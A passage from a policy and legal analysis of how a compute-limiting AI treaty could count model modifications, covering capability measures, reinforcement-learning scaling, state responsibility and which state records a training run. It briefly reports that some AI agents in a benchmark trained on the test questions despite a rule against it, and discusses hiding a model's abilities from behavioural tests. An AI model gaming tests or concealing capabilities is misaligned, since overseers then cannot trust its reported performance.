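d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

where C₁ to C₄ are the original's levels and C₁′ to C₄′ the modified model's. If a modification raises one level by 2 and lowers another by 1, d is 3. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to a measure of the largest single change, which would be 2 here, because successive changes in the same direction add up. A chain of modifiers could not hide a large change by splitting it, as long as an inspector compared the last version with the first.

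The other direct measure compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a statistic called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement):

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often the models agree and c_exp is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose both models answer 60 per cent of four-option questions correctly and give the same answer to 80 per cent of them. Unrelated models would agree on about 41 per cent, so κ is 0.66.

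The two measures can give opposite results. A modified model may answer every easy question as before and improve sharply on harder ones, which changes its profile but leaves most answers the same. Or it may get the same share right at each level of difficulty but on different questions, which changes its answers but not its profile. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can do. But a model that became much better at a few specific tasks would not count as new, even if those tasks were the ones that worried a government. A profile would also miss a model that became more inclined to use the same abilities harmfully. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding such inclinations to the profile but leave that for later work.

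Testing every modified model is laborious, so they also consider proxies, such as the money, compute or data that went into a modification, the variety of the data, and the "strength" of the change, such as the number of parameters altered. No proxy suits every kind of modification. Quantisation, which stores the parameters at lower precision, can change a model's behaviour, but in their table neither compute nor data applies to it. Low-rank adaptation, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra parameters, takes less compute than training all of them, so the same compute can mean different amounts of change. Adding a skill is also much harder than removing one.

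They conclude that only experiments can show whether a proxy works, and they outline a protocol. Researchers would take one method of modification, vary its settings systematically on several models and measure how much each profile changed. A regulator would set a threshold on the proxy only if it predicted those changes well. As an example, they suggest quantising three older models, GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, to 8, 6 and 4 bits.

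### What the same compute buys

Until recently, most modifications used little compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a review of 16 ways to enhance a trained model. Most took less than 1 per cent of the pre-training compute and improved the model about as much as five times more pre-training would have. Some, such as giving the model tools or improving its instructions, involved no training. On those figures, M understated the change by a factor of several hundred.

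Since then, developers have used far more compute for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, equal to 3.75 per cent of the pre-training compute, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Cursor then added about three times the original compute to make Composer 2. Modifications therefore range from a negligible share of B to several times B, and researchers have begun to measure what the added compute achieves.

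*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a fixed amount of compute, ten hours on one H100 chip, to improve a small base model on a chosen test using any training method. It covered four base models and seven tests. At the chip speed in MIRI's figures, each run used at most 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 2,800 times less than MIRI's limit for post-training. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score on function calling (writing correctly formed commands to other software) from 1.5 to 75.9 per cent, but on competition mathematics only from 1.7 to 5.0 per cent. One agent raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on function calling, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own general-purpose version.

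Part of the improvement came from learning the format of the tests. The untrained models averaged 7.5 per cent across all seven tests, and the best agent's models averaged 23.2. When Rank and colleagues included worked examples in the prompt, the untrained models reached 18.1, about two thirds of the same gain. The examples hardly helped on function calling, so the improvement there did come from training.

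The gain from a fixed budget has also grown. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published eight months later, reports an average score of 32.9 per cent for an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, again with ten hours on a single chip. Measured from the untrained score of 7.5 per cent, that is about 60 per cent more improvement for the same compute. A threshold that lets through only minor changes this year may let through larger ones next year, even if nobody changes it.

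The training method can matter more than the amount of compute. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of improving the same 8-billion-parameter model, which initially scored 55.0 per cent on a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 chip-hours. Distillation from a larger teacher model raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 chip-hours, about fifteen times the gain per chip-hour. A ledger that counted only M would attribute about a tenth as much compute to a state that used distillation as to one that used reinforcement learning, even though distillation produced the higher score.

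Even with reinforcement learning alone, details that cost almost nothing can change the outcome. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as compute C increases:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C₅₀/C)^k)

R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C₅₀ is the compute that delivers half of the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. Doing the final layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, which the original method could not have reached with any amount of extra compute. The curve also shows how a large M can achieve little. If k is 1, a developer gets 90 per cent of the possible gain with nine times C₅₀, and doubling that compute adds only another 5 percentage points.

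Modifiers can also weaken a model's safeguards with very little compute.

### The base model matters more than the ratio suggests

Under the European ratio, the same M counts for less when the base model is larger, but Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that it can achieve more. They used chess as a stand-in for language-model training because they could control every stage. Across 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, they trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles.

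Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised a model's success rate by a fixed amount until the rate neared the top of the scale. That amount was larger for models with more pre-training data (correlation of 0.84). A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also reports that larger models learn more efficiently from the same compute.

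These results come from small models and narrow tasks, and the pattern did not hold on easy puzzles that strong models could already solve. But if it holds for frontier models, dividing M by B adjusts in the wrong direction for a rule meant to track capability. Although the Commission had a different aim, a treaty that copied its ratio would be most lenient towards the modifications that gain the most capability per operation.

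How much reinforcement learning changes a model also depends on what you measure. In the chess experiments, it reliably improved the chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt. The chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts rose much less, and for the larger models hardly at all. On easy puzzles, the training mostly reinforced good moves the model already preferred, but on hard ones it also brought out correct moves the model had almost never chosen. A government worried about reliable misuse would look at first-attempt success, while one worried about entirely new abilities would look at success within 16 attempts.

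Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied scores from about 7,000 finished models instead. For a given amount of pre-training compute, they estimated a ceiling, the level that the best 2 per cent of models reach after post-training. The relationship between compute and this ceiling stayed stable across model generations on four of six tests. The maths ceiling kept rising, and the one for instruction following shifted to a lesser extent. Base models were already close to the ceiling on knowledge tests but well below it on maths and instruction following.

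So B is a fairly good guide to what a modified model could achieve, which supports counting the whole model when a treaty caps capability. But B doesn't show whether a particular modifier has achieved it, and the modifier can't easily tell beforehand whether they will. Duan (2026) compared 18 post-training runs on two small base models in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, using up to 1,532 competition problems. Models trained from the same base mostly learned to solve the same problems, but there was little overlap between the two bases. The information available before training explained only 30 per cent of the predictable variation for one base and 24 per cent for the other.

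### Why regulators still use compute

That unpredictability supports MIRI's case for limiting compute rather than capability, because a company can estimate compute before training. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique for setting an upper bound in advance on how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model, and they doubted that one would appear soon. A rule based on behaviour can therefore apply only once the modified model exists.

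*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another outside study for the JRC, lists further advantages. Compute roughly tracks cost, so a threshold mainly affects developers with large budgets. The companies that rent out chips may be able to check how much compute was used without seeing a developer's secrets or running the model. Compute is also a single number, whereas a test result depends on which tests the examiner chose. Erben, Negele and colleagues consider compute the best proxy available before deployment, although its link with capability has weakened as developers rely more on synthetic data and on computation done while the model answers.

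They recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, and advise against using thresholds to track a fixed level of capability. A treaty rule on modifications, however, would have to work on thousands of far less advanced models.

### Testing, registering and combining

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Philipp Hacker of the European University Viadrina and Matthias Holweg of Oxford keep the one-third threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured review of whom a modification could harm and how. Either test can make the modifier a provider. A company that fine-tuned a chatbot on hate speech would count as a provider however little compute it used, while one that used well-curated industrial data normally would not. They accept a threshold as high as one third only because the scan is meant to catch harmful modifications that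 fall below it.

They rejected two simpler options. Treating every fine-tuning as substantial until tests prove otherwise would fit the Act's focus on risk, but many small companies couldn't do the testing. A compute threshold alone would be easy to apply, but it would miss small modifications with serious effects and any change that involves no training. One of their examples is connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's files.

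The scan takes few resources, but whoever modifies the model runs it. That may be acceptable where a court can later examine the documents and award damages, as in the EU. Two governments relying on such scans would each have to trust what the other says about its own companies.

Hacker and Holweg also propose running the same tests on the base model and the modified one and comparing the results. If a fault appears only in the modified version, the modifier caused it. This reveals more than testing the modified model alone, but it requires access to the original. They suggest a voluntary repository where developers deposit reference copies, which can run to terabytes, and a voluntary register where modifiers describe their changes. To encourage deposits, the law could presume that a fault came from the original developer if no reference copy existed. Open-weight models have less need of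 these measures, because anyone can keep a copy of the original.

The tests need not take much compute. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reports that a full audit of the fine-tuning methods it examines takes minutes to hours of compute, and identifies access as the greater obstacle. Zhang and colleagues evaluated about 2,400 open-weight models themselves and found that a well-chosen sample could give nearly the same results for roughly 20 per cent of the testing budget. Results go out of date as models change, so a developer that ships a new version several times a day, as Cursor does, would need either constant testing or an agreed range within which the model may change.

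Medical regulators have an arrangement of the second kind. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes along with a device, and later retraining that follows the plan needs no new application. For AI more generally, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), sets out several options. It is mainly about high-risk systems such as recruitment software, for which the AI Act already has a concept of substantial modification. The options include classifying changes by what they affect (the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the human oversight), listing changes that do and do not count as substantial, and setting numerical thresholds where these are workable.

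Lists are easy for engineers to use but can fall behind the technology. CERRE also suggests reviewing periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. This would catch modifications made in stages but create extra work for every developer. CERRE warns that an overly broad definition could discourage companies from improving their systems. These approaches are also harder to apply to general-purpose models, which usually have no assessed purpose to compare a change against, as high-risk systems do.

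In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems in sequence, and the supplier of the first updates it to estimate elderly patients' risks more accurately. The later systems are unchanged, but they now receive different risk scores and may perform worse. Neither M nor a test of the updated system alone would reveal this.

### Which errors a treaty could tolerate

Every test makes mistakes in both directions, and a government deciding whether to sign would also ask who could exploit them.

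| Test | Modifications it misses | Modifications it counts unnecessarily | What the other states must rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on M | Efficient or narrow training; quantisation; changes without training | Long runs with little gain | The count of added operations |
| Limit on M/B | The same, and very large runs on large bases | Modest runs on small bases | The counts for both M and B |
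| Behavioural tests, including joint tests | Abilities outside the tests or hidden from them | Differences in format or chance variation | Access to the models and an honest performance |
| Consequence scan | Risks the modifier overlooks or conceals | Risks that never materialise | The modifier's judgement |
| Register of modifications | Anything left out | Trivial changes | The modifier's honesty |
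| Compute trigger, then a test | Small runs below the trigger, and whatever the test misses | Few, if a test can clear a run | The count of operations and the test |

Counting a run unnecessarily is a less serious error than missing a modification that matters. The modifying state has to do some paperwork or use part of its allowance, and both sides can calculate the amount in advance. Missed modifications are at least lawful under a compute limit, and every signatory can see from the text that they are allowed. Any state's companies may train for ten hours on one chip, although states with better training methods or large teacher models gain more from each permitted operation.

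A behavioural test would reward concealment, because a modifier could easily make its model look unchanged by having it score badly. In *PostTrainBench*, one untrained model scored 8.5 per cent on a multiple-choice science test where guessing would have given 25, mostly because it did not answer in the required format. An inspector who found a low score could not easily tell whether the ability was missing or hidden. Scores can also be misleadingly high, since some of the agents trained on the test questions despite a rule against it.

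A treaty should therefore let test results add to a state's obligations but not excuse a run that crossed the compute limit. If a good result could excuse such a run, every modifier would have a reason to hide what its model could do. If tests could only add obligations, hiding an ability would leave the modifier no better off than under the compute limit alone. The treaty would then sometimes hold a state responsible for a large run that achieved nothing, but that is more tolerable than excusing a run because the modifier hid what its model could do. Any party could test modified models whose weights are public without permission. For closed models such as Composer 2, it would need the modifying state's cooperation, and without that it might have only the compute limit to rely on.

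The limit should also be a fixed amount of compute rather than a share of pre-training compute. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75 per cent as much compute as its pre-training, which is below both the European one-third threshold and Pistillo and Villalobos's 15 per cent threshold, but it probably exceeded MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP. No practical limit would catch the smallest modifications. Even MIRI's threshold for advance approval, 10²² FLOP, is about 280 times what the agents in *PostTrainBench* used, and a threshold low enough to cover their runs would require governments to approve almost every fine-tuning run in the world.

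## Which state answers for the added compute?

A limit on added compute restricts how much training a company may do, but treaties bind states, and a state isn't automatically responsible for what its companies do. The general rules on when a state is responsible are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Governments have never turned the Articles into a treaty, but lawyers generally regard them as customary law, which binds every state. A state is responsible for a wrong only if the conduct counts as its own (attribution) and breaches one of its obligations.

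### When a training run is an act of the state

The Commission chose not to attribute to each state everything that its citizens and companies do, because it wanted to limit responsibility to the state as an organisation and to leave people room to act on their own account. Four of the Articles contain exceptions that could matter for AI training.

Article 4 covers the state's organs at every level of government. If a laboratory belonging to a defence ministry or a provincial government trained K2.5 further, the training run would be an act of the state.

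Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private security firm that guards prisoners, but only while they use that authority. A company with a legal mandate to inspect data centres could fall under this article during an inspection, but not while training a model to sell.

Article 8 covers private parties that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contras, a rebel force that Washington financed and supplied. The contras' heavy dependence on American support was not enough to make the United States responsible for everything they did. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the particular operations. By that standard, a government is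 responsible if it orders a company to train a particular model, but subsidising the company's chips doesn't make it responsible for what the company trains on them. International law also treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the government uses its ownership to bring about a particular result.

Article 11 covers private conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The militants who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 were not at first acting for Iran, but the Court treated the occupation as Iran's act once the Iranian authorities had endorsed it and decided to prolong it. Mere approval isn't enough, so a minister who congratulates a company on its new model doesn't make the training run an act of the state.

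None of the four fits Composer 2, which Cursor, a private company, trained to sell to programmers. If a treaty's parties promised only to stay under a cap themselves, Cursor could exceed it a hundredfold and the United States would still be in compliance.

States can agree to stricter rules in a treaty, either by accepting direct responsibility for private training runs or by agreeing to prohibit and prevent runs above the cap. Arms control treaties usually require prevention. Under a duty to prevent, a state answers for its own failure to act, so nobody has to attribute the company's conduct to it. In the Tehran case, Iran was in breach even before it adopted the embassy's occupation as its own, because it had failed to protect the embassy.

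### What a duty to prevent requires

Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica massacres of July 1995 shows that a state can breach its own obligations even when others' acts are not attributed to it. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), Serbia neither ordered the massacres nor had effective control over the Bosnian Serb forces that carried them out. The judges found by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had not committed genocide, but by twelve votes to three that it had violated its separate duty to prevent genocide.

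The Court described this as a duty of conduct, not of result, a standard lawyers call due diligence. A state must use "all means reasonably available" and is in breach if it manifestly fails to take measures within its power that might have helped. The other side doesn't have to prove that the measures would have worked. Belgrade had close political, military and financial ties with the Bosnian Serbs and could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, but it could not show that it had done anything to prevent the killings.

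Under a compute treaty with the same standard, a government would be in breach if it knew that one of its companies was likely to exceed the cap, had the power to stop it and did nothing. A government would not be in breach if it had inspected the company properly and been deceived. A run could therefore exceed the cap without any state breaching the treaty, but some state would still have to enter the run's operations in its ledger.

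The Court awarded Bosnia no compensation because it could not be sure that Serbian efforts would have prevented the genocide. The only remedy for that breach was a formal finding that Serbia had violated its duty. A state that complained about another's lax supervision of AI companies might also get only a formal finding, unless the treaty set its own penalties.

The Court also held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually takes place. Roma Tre University (2025) is stricter about due diligence duties in general, arguing that a state can be responsible for inadequate conduct even if no harm follows. The difference would matter if a government supervised no companies but none happened to exceed the cap. A treaty could settle the point by making supervision and reporting duties in their own right.

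Roma Tre University also sets a low threshold for when the duty arises. A state needs only an actual capacity to influence the source of the risk, which can be a corporation, and the influence can be partial or indirect. The host state, the modifying state and even a country that could threaten to withhold chips could all have such a duty towards a single training run. States can share a duty to prevent, but too many have the capacity to influence a run for that capacity to determine which state's ledger should include the compute.

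Without a treaty, existing law wouldn't fill the gap. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A United Nations paper on due diligence traces this duty through later cases. But training a large model doesn't violate other states' rights unless a treaty makes it a violation. The African Union also argues that a state need only take feasible measures within its capacity and doesn't have to guarantee how others use its territory. Its statement, which concerns cyberspace, is reproduced in *Due diligence*, a page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre. And a host state that rents out chips without asking what its customers train could say it didn't know what they were training.

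### How the Chemical Weapons Convention reaches private companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is an example of a treaty that regulates private conduct through national law. Article VII of the convention requires each party to bar people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing anything the convention forbids states to do. Parties must adopt the "necessary measures" in national law and report them to the OPCW, the organisation in The Hague that oversees the convention.

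Article VII also requires parties to extend their criminal law to what their nationals do abroad, but many have not. When the convention had been in force for 27 years, OPCW (2024) counted 131 parties, or 68 per cent, that had done so in full and another seven that had done so in part, although 99 per cent had set up the national authority that the convention requires.

Even full compliance might not cover AI companies. An earlier OPCW report explains that the provision on conduct abroad applies to "natural persons", meaning human beings. It requires a party to be able to prosecute a citizen who makes a chemical weapon in another country, but not a company that does the same. A compute treaty that copied this provision would cover engineers who travelled abroad to train a model, but not necessarily their employer.

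MIRI's draft agreement also works through national law. The limits in Article IV apply to a government's own runs, and each party agrees "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed them. Scher and colleagues say governments could follow the precedent of the 1998 US statute that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to companies in the United States.

The draft doesn't specify whether a state has "permitted" a run that a company hid from it. It probably hasn't, on the reasoning in the Bosnian case. But Article I contains an unqualified promise to prohibit and prevent, and another party could argue that the promise has no exceptions.

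### What "within its jurisdiction" leaves open

The draft defines twenty terms but not "jurisdiction." Under general international law, a state has jurisdiction over its territory and over its nationals abroad, including companies incorporated under its law. So when a company from one state trains a model on chips in another, both states have jurisdiction of some kind.

If the parties read Article IV broadly, both states must report the run, and both might enter it in their ledgers, counting the same operations twice. If each state reads it narrowly, neither reports the run. The host state can say that its data centre only rents out machines and that the entity conducting the run is abroad. The modifying state can say that the run takes place outside its territory.

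Other provisions favour the host state. Inspectors must be physically present at the training facility before they approve a run above 10²² FLOP. Each party must also keep a register of its chip clusters and their locations, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. These provisions make the host state the natural supervisor of the machines, but they don't determine which state accounts for the operations.

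A run spread across several countries is harder still to assign. The draft defines a cluster to include chips "networked to perform workloads together", even if they are far apart. Chips in two parties' jurisdictions could therefore form a single cluster. Both parties would have to declare it, but the text has no rule for dividing its operations between them.

Borrowing wording from another treaty wouldn't help much. The Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to prevent prohibited activities within its territory, under its jurisdiction "or under its control anywhere". That is harder to evade than MIRI's wording because any of several links between a state and an activity creates a duty. But it also gives more states a duty, without settling which of them answers for the added compute.

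Before signing, governments would want to know whether a foreign customer's training run would count as their own. Under the draft, the parties assume that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues expect that the other parties might have to disable the chips of a party that keeps violating the agreement.

### Five tests for choosing a state

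A treaty could use any of five facts to decide which state a run belongs to.

The location of the chips is the easiest criterion to verify, because inspectors can compare a host state's entries with the chips on its territory. But the host may get nothing from the run except rent. If every state had an allowance, foreign customers could use up the allowance of a small country with large data centres, and its government might turn them away.

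A developer is established in the country under whose law it is incorporated. Public records show which country that is, but the developer can easily change it, because a company can set up a subsidiary in another country within days.

A rule based on ownership or control assigns responsibility to the state of whoever ultimately runs the group, rather than the subsidiary's state. This is harder to evade, but inspectors may have to trace control through holding companies in countries that keep ownership secret. A joint venture may also be controlled by two companies in different states.

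Another possibility is to ask who ordered and paid for the run, which comes closest to identifying who decided to do it. But companies keep the contracts that would show this confidential, and the money may come from investors in a dozen countries.

The place of release is the test closest to the EU's approach, since the AI Act applies when a provider places a model on the EU market. But it doesn't suit a cap, because release comes after training, some models are never released, and anyone in the world can download open weights on the day they appear.

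The table applies the five tests to Composer 2, using the earlier estimate of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the compute that Cursor added.

| Test | State | Entry (FLOP) | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | United States and, if generated attempts count, at least one European state | 1.8 × 10²⁵, divided between them | The division, which Cursor has not published |
| Establishment of the developer | United States | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Little |
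| Ownership or control | United States | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Little, since Cursor's later owner is American too |
| Who ordered and paid | United States | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Little, since Fireworks AI, which ran some of the clusters, is also American |
| Place of release | United States, or every state with customers | 1.8 × 10²⁵, once or many times over | What "release" means for an online product |

A European state could answer for a large amount of the added compute only if responsibility followed the location of the chips. If all of Cursor's added compute had gone into reinforcement learning, with one round of training on each token, and European clusters had generated every attempt, those clusters would have performed a quarter of the added compute by the usual estimate, or 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The true figure is probably much lower, because Fireworks also generated attempts in the United States. But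 even a fortieth of 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training.

### Chips rented in Malaysia

Composer 2 is a fairly easy case because nearly everyone involved in the added training was American. The Wall Street Journal reported a harder case in June 2025. Four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. Their employer, a Chinese AI company that the newspaper didn't name, had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers were to train a model there and take it back to China.

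The company had rented the servers through a subsidiary in Singapore. When the data centre asked for a Malaysian customer instead, the company registered one, with three local directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

Malaysia answers for the run if the test is location. If the test is establishment, Singapore answered for it first and Malaysia later, although the work had not changed. China answers for it if the test is control, provided that an inspector can identify who is behind the offshore holding company, or if the test is who ordered and paid for the run. The place of release gives no answer until the company releases the model, which it may never do.

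If each server held the usual eight chips, the company had 2,400 chips. If those chips were as fast as H100s, then at the speed in MIRI's figures, together they would reach the draft's limit for post-training in about half a day and its limit for new models in about five days.

American export controls apply to Nvidia's advanced chips even after they leave the United States, but at the time they mainly governed where the chips could go, not who could use them remotely. In guidance issued in May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew the chips would train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or certain other countries. The warning didn't cover ordinary commercial training. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote use of controlled chips under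 export control law. A licence for remote use would determine who may rent the chips, but not whether Malaysia or China had to account for the run.

### How space law deals with shared launches

Satellites raise a similar problem, because a company in one country may hire a company in another to launch its satellite from a site in a third. Three treaties deal with different parts of this problem.

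Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes a state directly responsible under international law for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Nobody has to prove that the government instructed or controlled the company. The article also requires the "appropriate" state to authorise private activities and supervise them continuously. But the treaty defines neither "national activities" nor "appropriate", so a compute treaty with the same wording would identify which state is meant no more clearly than MIRI's clause does.

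Under the Liability Convention of 1972, several states can be liable for the same space object. The convention defines a launching state as one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. The definition therefore combines the location test with a test of who ordered the launch. If two or more states launch an object jointly, a victim can claim full compensation from any of them, and the one that pays can recover shares from the others. The launching states can also agree on those shares in advance.

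The Registration Convention of 1975 requires one entry for each object. If an object has several launching states, they decide together which one will put it on its national register. The others remain liable for damage.

A launch is hard to hide and happens at one place and time, whereas a training run can continue for months in several buildings. Joint liability works for compensation because the victim collects only once, but if every state involved in a training run entered all of the run's compute in its ledger, the total would again count the same operations several times.

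### One state for the ledger, several with a duty to prevent

A compute treaty could borrow both the single registration and the shared responsibility. One possible version has five parts:

- Each party where some of the chips stand, where the developer is established, or from which someone controls the developer must do what it reasonably can to prevent a run above the cap. It must also report any run that needs approval.
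- Before the run starts, these parties choose one of themselves to enter the added compute.
- If they can't agree, the entry goes to the party from which the company that ordered the run is ultimately controlled.
- If that state is outside the treaty, each party that hosts some of the chips enters the operations performed on its territory.
- The entry stays where it is if the company later moves or changes hands.

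The United States would record the compute added for Composer 2, and any European host would have to report the part of the run it hosted. If China and Malaysia were both parties, China would record the run on the rented servers unless the two states had agreed otherwise. Malaysia would still have to stop the run if it was going to exceed the cap.

Each state's duty would depend on what it was able to do, as in the Bosnian case. Malaysia could send inspectors or cut off the power, while China could order the parent company to stop. Under the earlier arrangement, Singapore could have questioned the subsidiary that signed the contract, but it probably could not have done much more.

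The default matters more than states' right to agree on a different rule, because a state that benefits from the default has little reason to negotiate. A default based on control keeps host states from using up their allowances on other countries' models, but it also means that inspectors can't check a state's ledger just by counting the chips on its territory. They would have to compare the hosts' reports with the ledger entries of the states that ordered the runs. The total compute in the reports should match the total in the entries worldwide.

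### Companies that move

Suppose each state may enter 10²⁵ FLOP a year, and a company wants to use 3 × 10²⁵. If the state where the developer was established entered the compute, the company could set up subsidiaries in three states and use 10²⁵ through each. If the state where the chips were located entered it, the company could rent chips in three states. Under the control test, the parent company's state would enter all three runs, so the company would gain nothing by splitting them.

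The parent company can also move. Its past runs would stay on the ledger of the state where they were first entered, but its future runs would count elsewhere. Under space law, a launching state similarly remains a launching state after its company has sold the satellite to a foreign buyer.

A state with an unused allowance might try to attract companies, as some countries register ships whose owners live elsewhere. The treaty could make this harder by basing a company's home state on where its managers work and make decisions. A company that moved its managers as well would really have relocated, and its new home state would have the power to supervise it. The old state could probably not be expected to do anything more.

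Relocation is mainly a problem for allowances given to states. It would affect a limit on each model's total compute much less, because that total doesn't depend on which state makes the entry.

### States that stay outside the treaty

A treaty can't bind a state that hasn't consented to it, so the rule works differently depending on who is outside.

If the modifying state is not a party but the host state is, the host can refuse to allow the run. MIRI's draft goes further and would bar non-parties from owning or operating AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. A host state that admitted foreign customers would have to enter their runs in its ledger, which would give it a reason to ask who they were.

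The modifying state's task is harder if it is a party and the host is not. It still has to record the run, but it cannot send inspectors to the data centre and may learn of the run only from the company's own records. It also needs a law that covers what its companies do abroad, and the record of the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that many governments would be slow to pass one. A treaty could require a state to have such a law before its companies are allowed to train on chips outside the parties' territory.

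If both states are outside, nobody makes an entry, and the parties can only apply pressure. Article I of MIRI's draft requires them to help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent dangerous development in non-party states. Scholefield and colleagues also review a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others that relies on trade. An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, not individual companies, for their oversight of AI. Certified states could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states and stop selling them specialised chips. A government would answer for private developers through the quality of its supervision, and nobody would have to decide which state each run belongs to. But if a company had its head office in one certified state and its chips in another, it might still be supervised by neither.

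Some governments might cooperate without joining the agreement. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan under their draft agreement, mainly because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. A host state that didn't want to sign could similarly accept inspections of its data centres, and the modifying state would make the entries.

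Rented chips also affect how quickly a party might need to leave the treaty. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A state that saw a non-party start building would have time to respond. But a company that rents servers in an existing data centre needn't build anything. In four months, 2,400 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Cursor added to make Composer 2.

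## What does the releasing state still answer for?

If such a treaty had been in force when Cursor trained Composer 2, China would have had no duty over the training run, because the chips, the developer and its owners were all in other countries. But about a quarter of the compute behind the model came from Moonshot, which had published K2.5 for anyone to use. China would have recorded that compute in its own ledger, and the other parties might still ask whether China should answer for what the release made possible.

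### Does release end the matter?

A second entry for Moonshot's 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count the same operations twice. An entry for Cursor's operations would be worse, because a releasing state can't limit what others add once the weights are public. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 together would add an estimated 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to China's account, almost nine times what Moonshot used. A rival government could deliberately use up China's allowance by having its own companies train Chinese models further.

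On the other hand, the release saved every later modifier the cost of training the base model. MIRI estimates that 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, so anyone who starts from K2.5 saves about six million dollars on compute, and a thousand modifiers save about six billion. Under a low cap, the weights would be worth even more, because companies could start from a model that nobody could lawfully train any more. Only China could have prevented this, by forbidding publication.

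A government has full control over whether model weights are published, but almost none over them after the upload. This justifies giving it duties about the decision to publish, but does little to justify counting other countries' training runs as its own. Existing law might still make it responsible for those runs if publishing the weights counts as helping another state break the treaty.

### Publication as aid or assistance

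Under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible if it helps another state commit a wrongful act. The International Court of Justice said in 2007 that the article reflects customary law, so it would apply even if a compute treaty didn't mention assistance. The official commentary on the Articles sets out three conditions. First, the helping state must know the circumstances that make the act wrongful. Second, it must intend its help to facilitate the act, and the help must actually do so. Third, the act must be one that would also be wrongful if the helping state committed it.

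Article 16 also requires two states, one that commits the wrongful act and one that helps. Moonshot's upload is not an act of China, nor is Cursor's training run an act of the United States. If the United States broke the treaty, it did so by failing to supervise Cursor, and the published weights did not help it do that, even though they helped Cursor train a model. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the Court noted that Article 16 was not directly relevant because it concerns relations between two states. An analysis in Just Security, an online legal journal, discusses whether the rule extends to a state's help for armed groups. Even if it does, the releasing state itself would have to provide the help, not just one of its companies.

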